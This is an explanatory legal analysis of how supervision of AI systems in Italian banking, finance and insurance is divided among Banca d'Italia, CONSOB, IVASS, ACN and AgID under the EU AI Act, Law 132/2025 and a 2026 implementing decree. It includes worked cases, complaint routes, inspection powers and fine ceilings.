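# Who supervises AI in Italian banking, finance and insurance: Banca d'Italia, CONSOB and IVASS alongside ACN and AgID

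## The Italian law, the EU rule behind it and the five authorities

Five Italian public authorities share supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) in banking, finance and insurance. Three of them are financial supervisors. Banca d'Italia, the central bank, supervises banks and other lenders. CONSOB, the companies and stock exchange commission, supervises the securities markets and the firms that sell investments. IVASS, the insurance supervision institute, supervises insurers and the intermediaries who distribute their policies. The other two are government agencies with no financial brief. ACN, the National Cybersecurity Agency, protects the country's networks and since 2025 has also been the general enforcer of AI rules. AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy, steers the digitalisation of public administration and oversees the organisations that certify AI systems.

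Three legal texts determine which of the five authorities a bank or an insurer has to deal with. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI and applies directly in every member state. Law 132/2025, Italy's national AI law of 23 September 2025, names the Italian authorities in its Article 20. Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 (the 2026 decree) gives those authorities their powers and procedures. Article 20 makes ACN and AgID the national AI authorities and leaves the financial supervisors the role they have under Article 74(6) of the AI Act. It doesn't describe that role, which is set out in the EU text.

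### Market surveillance, notification and high-risk systems

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, trace the AI Act's enforcement system to a long-standing EU framework for goods, which relies on two types of authority. A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems on the market or in use comply with the Act, and takes action when they do not. A notifying authority assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies, the organisations that examine AI systems before they go on sale. Most of the general powers of market surveillance are in an older product law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, but any specific rules in the AI Act take precedence.

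Notification currently has very little to do with finance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states in a recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles) that among the uses in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. The provider of a credit-scoring system therefore needs no outside certificate, and AgID has no certifiers of such systems to oversee.

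Annex III matters a great deal for the other authorities because it lists many of the uses that make an AI system high-risk, the category with the strictest duties. Two entries concern finance directly. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, and point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Recital 156 of the AI Act notes that most AI systems are not high-risk, but that market surveillance authorities may take measures against any AI system that presents a risk.

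The duties also differ between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a bank buys a scoring model from a software company, the bank is the deployer and the software company is the provider. A bank that builds its own model and uses it in its own branches is both.

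### Article 20, clause by clause

The official text of the law, the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), covers the authorities in five paragraphs, the first two of which are the most important.

The first sentence of paragraph 1 designates AgID and ACN as "Autorità nazionali per l'intelligenza artificiale" (national authorities for AI). It also preserves the role of Banca d'Italia, CONSOB and IVASS as market surveillance authorities under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, in a clause beginning "ferma restando l'attribuzione" (roughly "without prejudice to the attribution").

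Three lettered points follow:

- Under letter (a), AgID promotes innovation and the development of AI. It also sets the procedures for notifying, assessing, accrediting and monitoring the bodies that verify whether AI systems conform to the rules, and carries out those tasks.
- Under letter (b), ACN is responsible for supervising AI systems, including inspections and penalties. It promotes AI too, but only where cybersecurity is concerned.
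- Under letter (c), the two agencies jointly run regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out new systems under an authority's eye. Here the law makes a second exception for finance: it leaves in place the separate rules of a 2019 decree-law for experiments with AI systems that financial institutions intend to market, put into service or use.

Paragraph 2 makes the formal designations that Article 70 of the AI Act requires of each member state, with AgID as the notifying authority and ACN as a market surveillance authority and the single point of contact with the EU institutions. Before these designations, Parliament repeated the reservation for the financial supervisors almost word for word. The repetition is useful because paragraph 2 sets no other limit on ACN's market surveillance, and without it a reader could take ACN to be the authority for credit scoring as well.

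The remaining paragraphs are about relations with everyone else. Paragraph 3 creates a Coordination Committee at the Prime Minister's office, which the heads of the financial supervisors join when their matters are on the table. Paragraph 4 preserves the powers of two other regulators, for communications and for data protection. The second of these, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, can thus still examine a credit score under privacy law whichever authority examines it under the AI Act. (Paragraph 5 is a technical amendment about AgID's seat on a cybersecurity body.)

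In Italian law, "national authorities for AI" means only AgID and ACN. Law 132/2025 requires the government to agree the national AI strategy with these two authorities, but not with the financial supervisors. Article 19(4) requires the government to consult the supervisors on how it carries out the strategy, and describes them as market surveillance authorities ("in qualità di autorità di vigilanza del mercato"). A bank therefore cannot conclude that Banca d'Italia has no powers over its AI just because a list of "AI authorities" omits Banca d'Italia.

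### The conditions in Article 74(6)

The European Commission's *Article 74* page has the current wording of the EU rule, following the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. If the rule's three conditions are all met, the market surveillance authority is the national authority that already supervises the institution under EU financial services law.

The rule applies only to high-risk systems. Banca d'Italia does not supervise a chatbot that tells customers a branch's opening hours under this rule just because a bank runs it.

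The firm that places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it must be a financial institution "regulated by Union financial services law". The rule covers institutions both as providers and as deployers, so it does not matter here whether a bank built its scoring model or bought it. The AI Act does not define "financial institution", but the 2026 decree does so for Italy.

Finally, the marketing or use of the system must be "in direct connection with the provision of those financial services". Suppose a bank uses one AI system to score loan applicants and another to sort job applications. Both are high-risk uses under Annex III, and the bank is a regulated institution in both cases. But hiring staff is not a financial service, and its connection to the bank's lending is indirect at best. The article gives the financial supervisor authority only "in so far as" the direct connection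 exists, so the bank answers to that supervisor for the first system and to ACN, the general authority, for the second.

Together, the three conditions leave the supervisors a fairly narrow field for now. In its explanatory report on the draft decree, included in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the Italian government takes their role under Article 74(6) to cover only the systems in points 5(b) and 5(c) of Annex III as it now stands. The article itself refers to high-risk systems in general, so a new financial entry in Annex III would widen the supervisors' field without any change to Article 74(6).

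The July 2026 amendments left Article 74 unchanged but amended Article 75. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI enforcement body, now has exclusive competence over AI systems that run on a general-purpose model (a model usable for many different tasks, such as a large language model) when the same company or group developed both the model and the system. This competence does not cover systems that financial institutions provide, to the extent that those systems fall under Article 74(6). A banking group that trained its own language model and built a credit-scoring system on it would therefore remain under its national supervisor for that system.

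### The option Italy did not use, and the reasons for the default

Article 74(6) is a default, and Article 74(7) lets a member state depart from it. The state may identify another relevant authority "in appropriate circumstances", provided that it ensures coordination. Italy could have tried to give credit scoring and insurance pricing to ACN by this route, which would have produced a single enforcer for nearly all AI systems. Parliament did the opposite: by tying the supervisors' role expressly to paragraph 6, it confirmed the default. (Article 74(7) also deals with reports to the European Central Bank on banks in the euro area's common supervisory system, and that part does not depend on the choice of authority.)

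Recital 158 of the AI Act sets out the case for the default. EU financial law already contains rules on internal governance and risk management, which regulated institutions must also follow when they use AI. A credit-scoring model is therefore subject to both financial law and the AI Act. If different authorities enforced the two, they could reach different views of the same model. Making the financial supervisor responsible for both is meant to keep their application coherent.

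There is also a practical argument, because according to the recital, supervisors can include their AI Act checks in the supervisory procedures they already run. The Act likewise merges some of a bank's AI duties on risk management, monitoring and documentation into its existing duties under banking law, and grants limited exemptions to avoid overlap. The same applies to insurers and insurance intermediaries.

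These are good reasons for banks and insurers but weaker ones for the securities markets. The recital lists six EU laws whose supervisors should take on the task. The laws cover bank capital, consumer credit, mortgages, insurance companies and the distribution of insurance, and none is mainly about trading or investment services. The list opens with "in particular", so it does not exclude CONSOB, but the drafters clearly had lending and insurance in mind.

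The recital is also broader than the article. It refers to "AI systems provided or used by regulated and supervised financial institutions", without mentioning high risk or a direct connection with a financial service. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot remove its conditions, so a bank cannot infer from the recital alone that it will deal with Banca d'Italia about all its AI.

### How closely the two texts match

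They match completely because the Italian clause has almost no content of its own. It takes three elements from the AI Act without naming them: high-risk systems, financial institutions and a direct connection. It does so with the phrase "ai sensi e secondo quanto previsto" ("pursuant to and in accordance with"), followed by the number of the EU provision. The verb also fits this reading, since only an attribution that already exists can be left in place.

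The clause names Banca d'Italia, CONSOB and IVASS, whereas Article 74(6) of the AI Act refers only to "the relevant national authority" for financial supervision. The clause does not divide the work among the three or give them any competence beyond the EU rule. Two other provisions in the text published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale support this reading. Article 1(2) requires the law to be interpreted and applied in conformity with the AI Act, and under Article 3(5) the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the Act.

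The government took the same view when it prepared the decree. Its explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica file describes the supervisors' role as unchanged, "secondo quanto previsto" ("as provided") by Article 74(6), and says the draft does not change the rules of each financial sector. Banca d'Italia can still use its banking law powers to act on a bank's AI for banking law purposes, even where Article 74(6) gives it no powers.

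Short descriptions tend to leave out these limits. Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, a legal website's summary of the final decree, says the three supervisors have full jurisdiction over high-risk systems used in the banking, financial and insurance sector. That is a reasonable summary, but using it as a test would give the wrong answer in the recruitment example above, where a bank uses a high-risk system that falls outside the supervisor's role under the AI Act.

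### From the law to the decree, and the date of the duties

Law 132/2025 entered into force on 10 October 2025 (Cleary Gottlieb, *La nuova legge italiana sull’IA*, 2025). It named the authorities and, in Article 24, delegated the drafting of their powers to the government. The Council of Ministers gave preliminary approval to a draft decree on 10 June 2026. On 3 July the minister for relations with Parliament sent it to the Senate and asked the committees to begin at once, although the opinions of ACN, AgID, the data protection authority and the body that represents regional and local government had not yet arrived. The data protection authority issued its opinion on 14 July (Garante Privacy, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna*, 2026). The final decree is dated 7 October 2026. According to Studio Cataldi, it appeared in the official journal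 the next day and entered into force on 23 October.

A later date matters more to lenders and insurers. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for every system that is high-risk because of Annex III, including those under points 5(b) and 5(c). Credit assessment is among the uses affected, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU said it postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The second reason fits Italy, whose decree was still a draft at the time.

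The postponement covers both the duties and the rules that classify a system as high-risk. It does not cover Article 74, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The financial supervisors are therefore already market surveillance authorities, with powers under the 2026 decree, but they have almost nothing to enforce under Article 74(6) before December 2027.

The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to systems that were on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Lenders revise their scoring models fairly often, and each revision will raise the question of whether the change was significant.

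## How to tell which authority is responsible for an AI system

A firm can find the authority responsible for its AI system by answering four questions in order:

1. Is the firm a financial institution under Article 1 of the 2026 decree?
2. Is the system high-risk?
3. Does the firm market or use the system in direct connection with a financial service?
4. Which law applies to that service: the banking law, the securities law or the insurance code?

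ACN is responsible if the answer to any of the first three questions is no. Otherwise, a financial supervisor is responsible, and the law that applies to the service determines which one. The main exception is that the European Commission's AI Office takes over from the Italian authorities for some systems that run on their developer's own general-purpose model.

The quotations from the decree here come from the July 2026 draft in the Senato della Repubblica file. According to Studio Cataldi, the final decree sets out the supervisors' role in the same two provisions, Article 5(b) and Article 17. A firm whose position depends on the exact wording should check the final text in Gazzetta Ufficiale no. 234 of 8 October 2026.

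### The list of financial institutions

The decree's definition of "financial institution", in Article 1(2)(g) of the draft, is a list of about thirty types of firm. It opens with "le banche italiane e le banche dell'Unione europea con succursale in Italia" (Italian banks and EU banks with a branch in Italy) and ends with insurers, reinsurers and insurance intermediaries. In between are:

- non-bank lenders on the register kept under Article 106 of the banking law, payment and e-money institutions, managers of bad loans, and Poste Italiane, the postal company, for its Bancoposta financial business
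- investment firms, fund managers, crowdfunding platforms for businesses, crypto-asset firms and administrators of significant benchmarks
- trading venues, central securities depositories and central counterparties, which run the trading and settlement of securities

The June 2026 version, Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo*, has the same list apart from small differences in style.

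The list omits software vendors, pension funds, credit brokers, independent financial advisers and the credit bureaus that sell scores to lenders, and it has no catch-all entry for other regulated firms. In its explanatory report, the government says the supervisors may use their AI Act powers "nei soli confronti degli istituti finanziari" (only towards financial institutions), as the decree defines them.

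A firm's location can also affect which authority is responsible. A German bank with a branch in Milan is on the list, but a German bank that lends to Italians online, without a branch, is not. Under the draft's wording, ACN would be responsible for the online lender's credit-scoring system. Article 74(6) of the AI Act instead gives responsibility to the national authority that supervises the bank under financial law, in this case chiefly a German one. The draft does not address this conflict. The list sets no branch condition for insurers.

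### High-risk systems, and everything left to ACN

ACN is responsible for AI systems that no other authority covers. Article 5(1)(a) of the draft makes it the market surveillance authority for AI systems in general, with no limit by sector or level of risk. Article 9(1) implies that ACN also has powers over financial institutions' systems that fall outside Article 74(6), and the explanatory report confirms that this includes systems that are not high-risk. ACN is therefore responsible for a bank's customer chatbot and for the tool its staff use to summarise contracts, but it must collaborate with the financial supervisors on such systems.

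Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose. A system with a purpose listed in Annex III of the AI Act is normally high-risk, but Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude otherwise, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, which excludes practically every consumer credit-scoring system. A bank might still claim it for a tool that sorts the documents in a loan application.

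If an authority doubts a bank's claim that its system is not high-risk, Article 80 of the AI Act lets the market surveillance authority re-examine the classification. However, which authority that is depends on the disputed classification, since ACN is responsible if the system is not high-risk and Banca d'Italia if it is. Article 16 of the draft doesn't resolve this, because it gives ACN the measures in Article 80 "fermo restando quanto previsto all'articolo 17" (without prejudice to Article 17), the article on the supervisors' powers. The better reading is probably that Banca d'Italia can examine the classification of any system that a bank uses to assess individual borrowers, because otherwise a bank could choose its authority by how it classified its own system.

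### How the draft divides the work among the three supervisors

Article 5(1)(b) of the draft divides the work by reference to the three main Italian statutes on financial services:

- Banca d'Italia is responsible for high-risk systems "utilizzati nell'erogazione di finanziamenti o di altri servizi finanziari" (used in providing loans or other financial services) under the banking law, Legislative Decree 385/1993.
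- CONSOB is responsible for high-risk systems "utilizzati nell'erogazione dei servizi finanziari" (used in providing the financial services) under the securities law, Legislative Decree 58/1998.
- IVASS is responsible for high-risk systems "utilizzati nell'esercizio dell'attività assicurativa o riassicurativa" (used in insurance or reinsurance business), and for those used in distributing insurance products, under the insurance code, Legislative Decree 209/2005.

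The responsible authority depends on the service the AI system is used for, not on the firm's licence. Many Italian banks, for example, sell life insurance at their branches. If a bank uses a high-risk system to assess applicants for a life policy, IVASS supervises that system, even though Banca d'Italia supervises the bank. Under the securities law, Banca d'Italia supervises the financial soundness of investment firms and CONSOB supervises their conduct, but the draft makes CONSOB alone responsible for high-risk AI in investment services.

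Under the current version of Annex III, the explanatory report gives Banca d'Italia only the credit assessments in point 5(b) and IVASS only the life and health insurance systems in point 5(c). It assigns nothing to CONSOB, which formally has the full powers of a market surveillance authority but currently has no systems to supervise.

There may be one small exception, which the explanatory report does not discuss. An investment firm may lend a client money to buy securities through the firm, which the securities law treats as an ancillary investment service. If the firm uses AI to check whether an individual client can repay, the system falls under point 5(b). The explanatory report would assign every system under that point to Banca d'Italia, but Article 5(1)(b) points to CONSOB here because the service comes under the securities law. An explanatory report can't override the article it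 explains, so CONSOB has the better claim if the final decree kept the draft's wording.

CONSOB would have regular work only if Annex III included a service under the securities law, such as AI that recommends investments to individuals or manages their portfolios. Adding motor insurance would increase only IVASS's work, and adding lending to companies would increase only Banca d'Italia's. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act (a form of secondary EU legislation), but only within the areas the annex already covers. Point 5 covers access to essential services and benefits. It is debatable whether investment advice is an essential service, and if it isn't, the EU legislators would have to amend the AI Act itself. Italy would not need to amend its decree in either case, because Article 5(1)(b) of the draft refers to high-risk systems in general.

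### Nine cases

The table applies the test to nine common cases, leaving the AI Office aside for the moment. The decree's articles have the draft's numbering.

| Case | Authority | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit score for consumers | Banca d'Italia | AI Act, Article 74(6) and Annex III, point 5(b); decree, Article 5(1)(b) |
| The same software, sold by a vendor that is not a financial institution | ACN for the vendor, Banca d'Italia for the bank | Decree, Articles 1(2)(g), 5(1) and 17(1) |
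| A life insurer's pricing model | IVASS | AI Act, Article 74(6) and Annex III, point 5(c); decree, Article 5(1)(b) |
| A motor insurer's pricing model | ACN | Outside Annex III, point 5(c); decree, Article 5(1)(a) |
| Fraud detection | ACN | Exception in Annex III, point 5(b); decree, Article 5(1)(a) |
| Automated investment advice | ACN | No entry in Annex III; decree, Article 5(1)(a) |
| A bank's recruitment tool | ACN | Annex III, point 4(a), but outside Article 74(6); decree, Article 5(1)(a) |
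| A practice banned by Article 5 of the AI Act | ACN | Outside Article 74(6); decree, Article 5(1)(a) |
| A pension fund's system | ACN | Not in the decree's Article 1(2)(g); decree, Article 5(1)(a) |

Point 5(b) covers credit scoring of natural persons only. If a bank scores both consumers and limited companies, Banca d'Italia supervises the consumer model and ACN supervises the company model, even if the same team built both.

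When a bank buys its scoring software, ACN checks that the vendor meets its duties as provider, which include most of the AI Act's requirements on design, data quality and documentation. Banca d'Italia checks that the bank meets its duties as deployer, such as human oversight. If Banca d'Italia finds a design flaw, it cannot order the vendor to correct it, because Article 17(1) of the draft gives Banca d'Italia powers only over supervised financial institutions.

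This split may not fit the AI Act. Article 74(6) assigns an authority to a system that a financial institution uses, and one could read it as covering the whole system, including the vendor. The draft instead assigns the authority according to the firm. The government's reading is easier to apply because Banca d'Italia has no existing relationship with most software companies, but a vendor that faces an order from ACN could dispute that reading.

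But if the bank puts its own name on the software or substantially modifies it, the bank becomes the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act, and Banca d'Italia also supervises the provider's duties. It is less clear which authority is responsible when a bank sells its scoring software to other lenders. The bank is a financial institution, and Article 74(6) covers placing a system on the market as well as using it, but selling software is not itself a financial service. Banca d'Italia still seems the more likely authority, because the explanatory report includes systems that supervised firms place on the market.

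**Insurance pricing.** IVASS supervises motor insurers and can examine their prices under insurance law, but it has no powers over motor pricing models under the AI Act. Mixed policies are harder to classify. Motor insurance in Italy often includes optional cover for the driver's own injuries, and point 5(c) does not specify whether accident cover counts as health insurance. An insurer that prices both with one model could therefore have to deal with IVASS under the AI Act for part of that model.

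Point 5(b) excludes systems that detect financial fraud, but only when they are used for that purpose. If a lender uses the same model to spot false identities and to estimate whether an applicant will repay, the repayment estimate is still a credit assessment, and Banca d'Italia supervises it.

**Investment advice.** A robo-adviser asks about a client's income and savings, much as a lender would, but uses the answers to choose suitable investments rather than to assess creditworthiness, so point 5(b) does not apply. CONSOB can still act under securities law if the advice is unsuitable. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bankitalia* reports a speech on 12 November 2026 in which Gian Luca Trequattrini, deputy director general of Banca d'Italia, said that control systems must grow along with new technology in the sale of financial products. For automated advice, the financial supervisors will have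 to rely on financial law for those controls, at least until Annex III changes.

**Staff tools.** A system that monitors loan officers and ranks their performance is harder to assign to an authority than a recruitment tool, because it can affect which loans they approve. It is high-risk under the employment entries of Annex III, and neither the AI Act nor the draft defines "direct connection". The explanatory report limits the financial supervisors to systems under points 5(b) and 5(c), so this system falls to ACN.

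**Banned practices.** These cases are the most likely to arise soon, because the bans already apply and the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits, among other things, some forms of social scoring, in which people are rated on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treated badly in an unrelated context. The explanatory report describes the financial supervisors as "competenti esclusivamente" (competent exclusively) for the high-risk systems in Article 74(6), so ACN enforces the bans.

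However, the two categories can overlap. For example, a life insurer might use an AI system to raise premiums based on customers' social media activity that has no bearing on their health. IVASS would supervise this as a pricing system under point 5(c), but the use of the data may also be illegal social scoring, which is a matter for ACN. Articles 5, 16 and 17 of the draft do not settle which authority should act first. If IVASS found the practice during an inspection, it would be safest for IVASS to refer the suspected social scoring to ACN and use its own powers under insurance law in the meantime.

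**Pension funds.** Italy has a separate supervisor for pension funds, COVIP, which Nassr, Dymacz and colleagues (2026) list with Banca d'Italia, CONSOB and IVASS among the contributors to their OECD report. Neither Law 132/2025 nor the draft decree makes COVIP a market surveillance authority for AI. However, EU law regulates occupational pension funds, so a fund could argue that it is a financial institution under Article 74(6) of the AI Act and that COVIP should be its authority. This argument has some force because the AI Act takes precedence over an Italian decree. Mortgage brokers, which EU law also regulates and the list also omits, could make the same argument for a financial supervisor.

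The dispute has little practical effect on pension funds at present, because an ordinary fund neither assesses borrowers nor prices life insurance. But some Italian pension products are life insurance contracts. The insurer that sells them is on the list, and IVASS supervises any AI it uses to assess or price the risk of individual customers.

### When the AI Office takes over

Article 5(1) of the draft reserves the AI Office's competence, so ACN and the financial supervisors defer to it wherever Article 75 of the AI Act applies. The Office's exclusive competence over systems that share a developer with their general-purpose model began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

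Most of the nine cases stay with the Italian authorities. Many pricing and fraud models are purely statistical and don't run on a general-purpose model. When a bank builds a tool on a language model, it usually takes the model from another company. Article 75 then does not apply, because the model and the tool have different developers.

The vendor's credit-scoring software is the case most likely to come under a different authority. Suppose a company that develops language models builds a scoring product on one of them and sells it to Italian banks. The exception for financial institutions does not cover the vendor, which isn't one. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* also mentions an exception for "certain high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III", without specifying which. Unless point 5(b) is among them, the AI Office replaces ACN as the vendor's authority.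 The vendor would then have to report serious incidents directly to the AI Office. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes this duty for all providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence.

It is less clear which authority supervises a bank that buys such a product. Article 74(6) makes Banca d'Italia responsible when a bank uses a high-risk system, but the exception in Article 75 refers to systems that financial institutions provide. If "exclusive" competence over a system extended to the firms that use it, Banca d'Italia would lose its role in checking how the bank uses the score. That would defeat the purpose of Article 74(6), which is to have one authority apply banking law and the AI Act together, so the narrower reading of Article 75 is more convincing.

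When a banking group trains its own general-purpose model, responsibility for the AI systems it builds on that model is split. Banca d'Italia remains responsible for the group's consumer credit scoring, but the exception for financial institutions covers only systems under Article 74(6). The AI Office, rather than ACN, is therefore responsible for lower-risk systems built on the same model, such as a customer chatbot or a robo-adviser.

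## How the financial supervisors investigate, make rules and impose fines

Suppose a bank with an annual turnover of €2 billion builds its own credit-scoring model and starts using it in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties take effect. The bank turns down an applicant from abroad and won't explain why. The applicant suspects that the model gives foreign-born customers lower scores. Banca d'Italia is the authority for this system, and the bank is both its provider and deployer.

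Articles 17 to 25 of the draft decree set out what can happen next. The details here come from the Italian government's June 2026 draft. The July explanatory report describes the same provisions but gives no amounts for the fines, so the figures below come from the June draft, and the final decree may have changed them.

### Two ways to complain

The applicant can complain to Banca d'Italia. Article 85 of the AI Act gives this right to any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act, so a consumer association could complain too. Article 18(1) of the draft has each market surveillance authority handle complaints under its own procedure. Banca d'Italia uses complaints to supervise the bank, and the draft gives it no power to award the applicant a loan or damages.

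Article 16(2) of the draft lists four triggers for ACN to open a case: a report of a serious incident, a complaint that is not manifestly unfounded, a referral from another authority, and ACN's own initiative. Article 17 has no such list for Banca d'Italia and the other financial supervisors. They can still investigate on their own initiative, but an applicant has little basis for insisting that they do.

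If the applicant wants a decision on the dispute itself, they can go to the Arbitro Bancario Finanziario, the out-of-court body for banking disputes. Article 18(3) of the draft lets this body, the Arbitro per le Controversie Finanziarie (investments) and the Arbitro Assicurativo (insurance) hear claims that a firm has breached the AI Act. The firm must belong to the body's scheme, the breach must have occurred in an activity that the body covers, and the AI system must be one that a financial supervisor oversees under Article 74(6). According to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica file, the systems that currently qualify are those for credit scoring at the banking body and those for life and health insurance at the insurance body. The investment body has no AI Act cases for now.

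A driver who objects to a motor premium set by AI therefore can't rely on the AI Act before the insurance body. A borrower can't bring a claim against a software vendor before the banking body, because the vendor is not a financial institution. The banking body's decisions do not bind banks, but it publishes the names of banks that ignore them.

The applicant's best claim before the banking body is probably that the bank didn't explain its decision. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to a clear account of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and the applicant can easily show that the bank gave none. Proving that the model is biased would take data that only the bank has, and Banca d'Italia is in a much better position to get it.

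### Duties that a bank meets through its existing rules

Banca d'Italia first has to work out which of the AI Act's duties a bank already meets by following banking rules. Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing and data management. A bank meets most of this duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. It must separately meet the requirements for managing the AI system's risks, monitoring the system after its launch and reporting serious incidents, though it can build the risk management into its existing procedures.

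The AI Act requires a bank to keep its model's technical documentation and automatic logs with the files that financial law already requires. As a deployer, the bank must also monitor how the model works in practice, and it meets that duty by following its governance rules.

These concessions do not help the bank with the applicant's complaint. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their training data for possible biases. Good internal governance does not replace that examination, human oversight of the model or the explanation under Article 86.

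The bank must also assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 of the AI Act imposes this duty on deployers of credit-scoring systems and of life and health insurance systems, who must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Banca d'Italia should therefore already have the bank's own assessment of the discrimination risk when the complaint arrives.

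### Inspections, corrective orders and tests

Article 17(1) of the draft does not list the supervisors' powers. It refers instead to the AI Act and to Articles 14 and 16 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the product law behind EU market surveillance. Under Article 14 of that law, an authority can:

- demand documents, technical specifications and data, including access to embedded software
- inspect without notice and enter business premises
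- obtain samples of a product and reverse-engineer them
- order a firm to end a breach, and restrict or withdraw the product if the firm fails to act

The EU wrote these powers with physical goods in mind, so the AI Act adds that authorities may inspect and test AI systems remotely. It also gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data that the provider used to train and test it. Banca d'Italia could get access to the source code only if it gave reasons for its request, needed the code to assess compliance, and had found that checks based on the data and documentation were not enough.

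In this case, Banca d'Italia could count the foreign-born borrowers in the training data and check how the model scored them. It could also test the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's country of birth. If the scores differ, it may not need to examine the model's code. For on-site work, it can call on the Guardia di finanza, Italy's financial police, under a 2005 law on savings that Article 17(1) leaves in place.

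If the model breaches the AI Act and puts people's rights at risk, Article 79 requires Banca d'Italia to order the bank to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most. Retraining and checking a scoring model can easily take longer, so the bank might have to return to an older model or to manual assessment in the meantime. If the bank fails to act, Banca d'Italia can prohibit or restrict the system. It can also fine the bank for the original breach.

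Banca d'Italia might have found the problem before launch if the bank had tested the model on real loan applications. Article 60 of the AI Act allows such tests in real conditions, normally for up to six months, if the participants consent and the provider can reverse or disregard the results. The market surveillance authority must approve the test plan. If it does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. Article 17(2) of the draft lets the financial supervisors check how a firm runs these tests and inspect them remotely or on site, without notice.

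### Rules that the supervisors can issue

Article 17(3) of the draft allows Banca d'Italia, CONSOB and IVASS to issue implementing rules in their own fields. The rules can take account of EU guidance on the AI Act and set out how a supervisor will use its powers. ACN has less freedom, because Article 15(3) leaves its inspection methods to a decree of the Prime Minister. The supervisors can also publish non-binding guidelines, recommendations and good practices under Article 11.

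The explanatory report limits implementing rules to the scope and purposes that EU law expressly provides for. Banca d'Italia could therefore tell banks how to submit their rights assessments or how it will organise inspections. It could hardly use Article 17(3) to set a minimum accuracy for credit scores, because the AI Act contains no such figure and Law 132/2025 adds no obligations to those in the Act. Such a rule would need a basis in banking law.

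### Orders and public statements instead of fines

Under Article 22 of the draft, if a breach caused little harm or danger, the supervisor can order the firm to end it and not repeat it, rather than impose a fine. The supervisor can also specify the steps and the deadline. If the breach is already over, the supervisor can instead publish a statement that describes it and names the firm responsible.

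A single missing explanation might qualify for an order, but a biased model that has scored thousands of applicants almost certainly would not. If the bank ignores the order, Banca d'Italia imposes a fine increased by up to one third, within the normal ceiling. A fine that would have been €600,000 could then be €800,000.

Article 22 makes these measures an alternative to a fine. Governo italiano's *Decreto legislativo 25 giugno 2026, n. 128* (2026) made the securities law more flexible by letting Banca d'Italia and CONSOB combine an order or a public statement with a fine. The draft AI decree preserves the supervisors' powers under their own sector's law, so a bank that breaches both the AI Act and financial law could still face a combination of measures.

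### The ceilings for a large bank and a small lender

Article 23 of the June draft sets two limits on the fine for each type of breach, a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher limit applies to large firms. For small and medium-sized firms, the draft refers to Article 99(6) of the AI Act, which applies the lower one. The table compares the bank with a small independent lender that has a turnover of €20 million.

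| Breach | Limits in the June draft | Bank, €2 billion | Small lender, €20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €600,000 |
| Deployer's duties | €1 million or 0.5% | €10 million | €100,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €200,000 |

The biased training data would breach the provider's duties, for which the maximum fine is €60 million. The missing explanation comes under the deployer's limits, so the maximum is €10 million. The bank could be fined up to €20 million for misleading Banca d'Italia during the investigation, twice the maximum for failing to explain the decision. If the bank had bought the model, only the two lower maximums would apply to it, and ACN would deal with the vendor.

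The low ceiling for deployers may conflict with EU law. Article 99(4) of the AI Act applies the same limits to deployers as to providers, €15 million or 3%, which would raise the bank's ceiling for most deployer breaches from €10 million to €60 million. The government could argue that "up to" €15 million allows a lower national maximum. But the article also requires national penalties to follow the Act's own terms, and the bank's ceiling would otherwise be one sixth of the Act's maximum for the same conduct. The Commission could reasonably object if the final decree kept this ceiling. That objection would not apply to the penalty for the missing explanation, because Article 99(4) does not list Article 86 and member states can set that penalty themselves.

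**Small firms.** The lower limit makes a great difference to the small lender, since a €15 million fine would equal three quarters of its annual turnover. A firm qualifies if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The staff and turnover of linked companies count too, so a small subsidiary of a large banking group will usually not qualify.

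It is less certain which limit applies to somewhat larger firms. According to a recital in *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744* (Unione europea, 2026), the AI Act's measures for small firms should extend, where appropriate, to small mid-caps, which have up to 750 staff and €150 million in turnover. The June draft mentions only small and medium-sized firms and innovative start-ups. For a lender with a turnover of €100 million, the ceiling for a provider's breach is €3 million if the lower limit applies and €15 million if it doesn't. A lender of this size should check the amended Article 99(6), which takes precedence over the decree.

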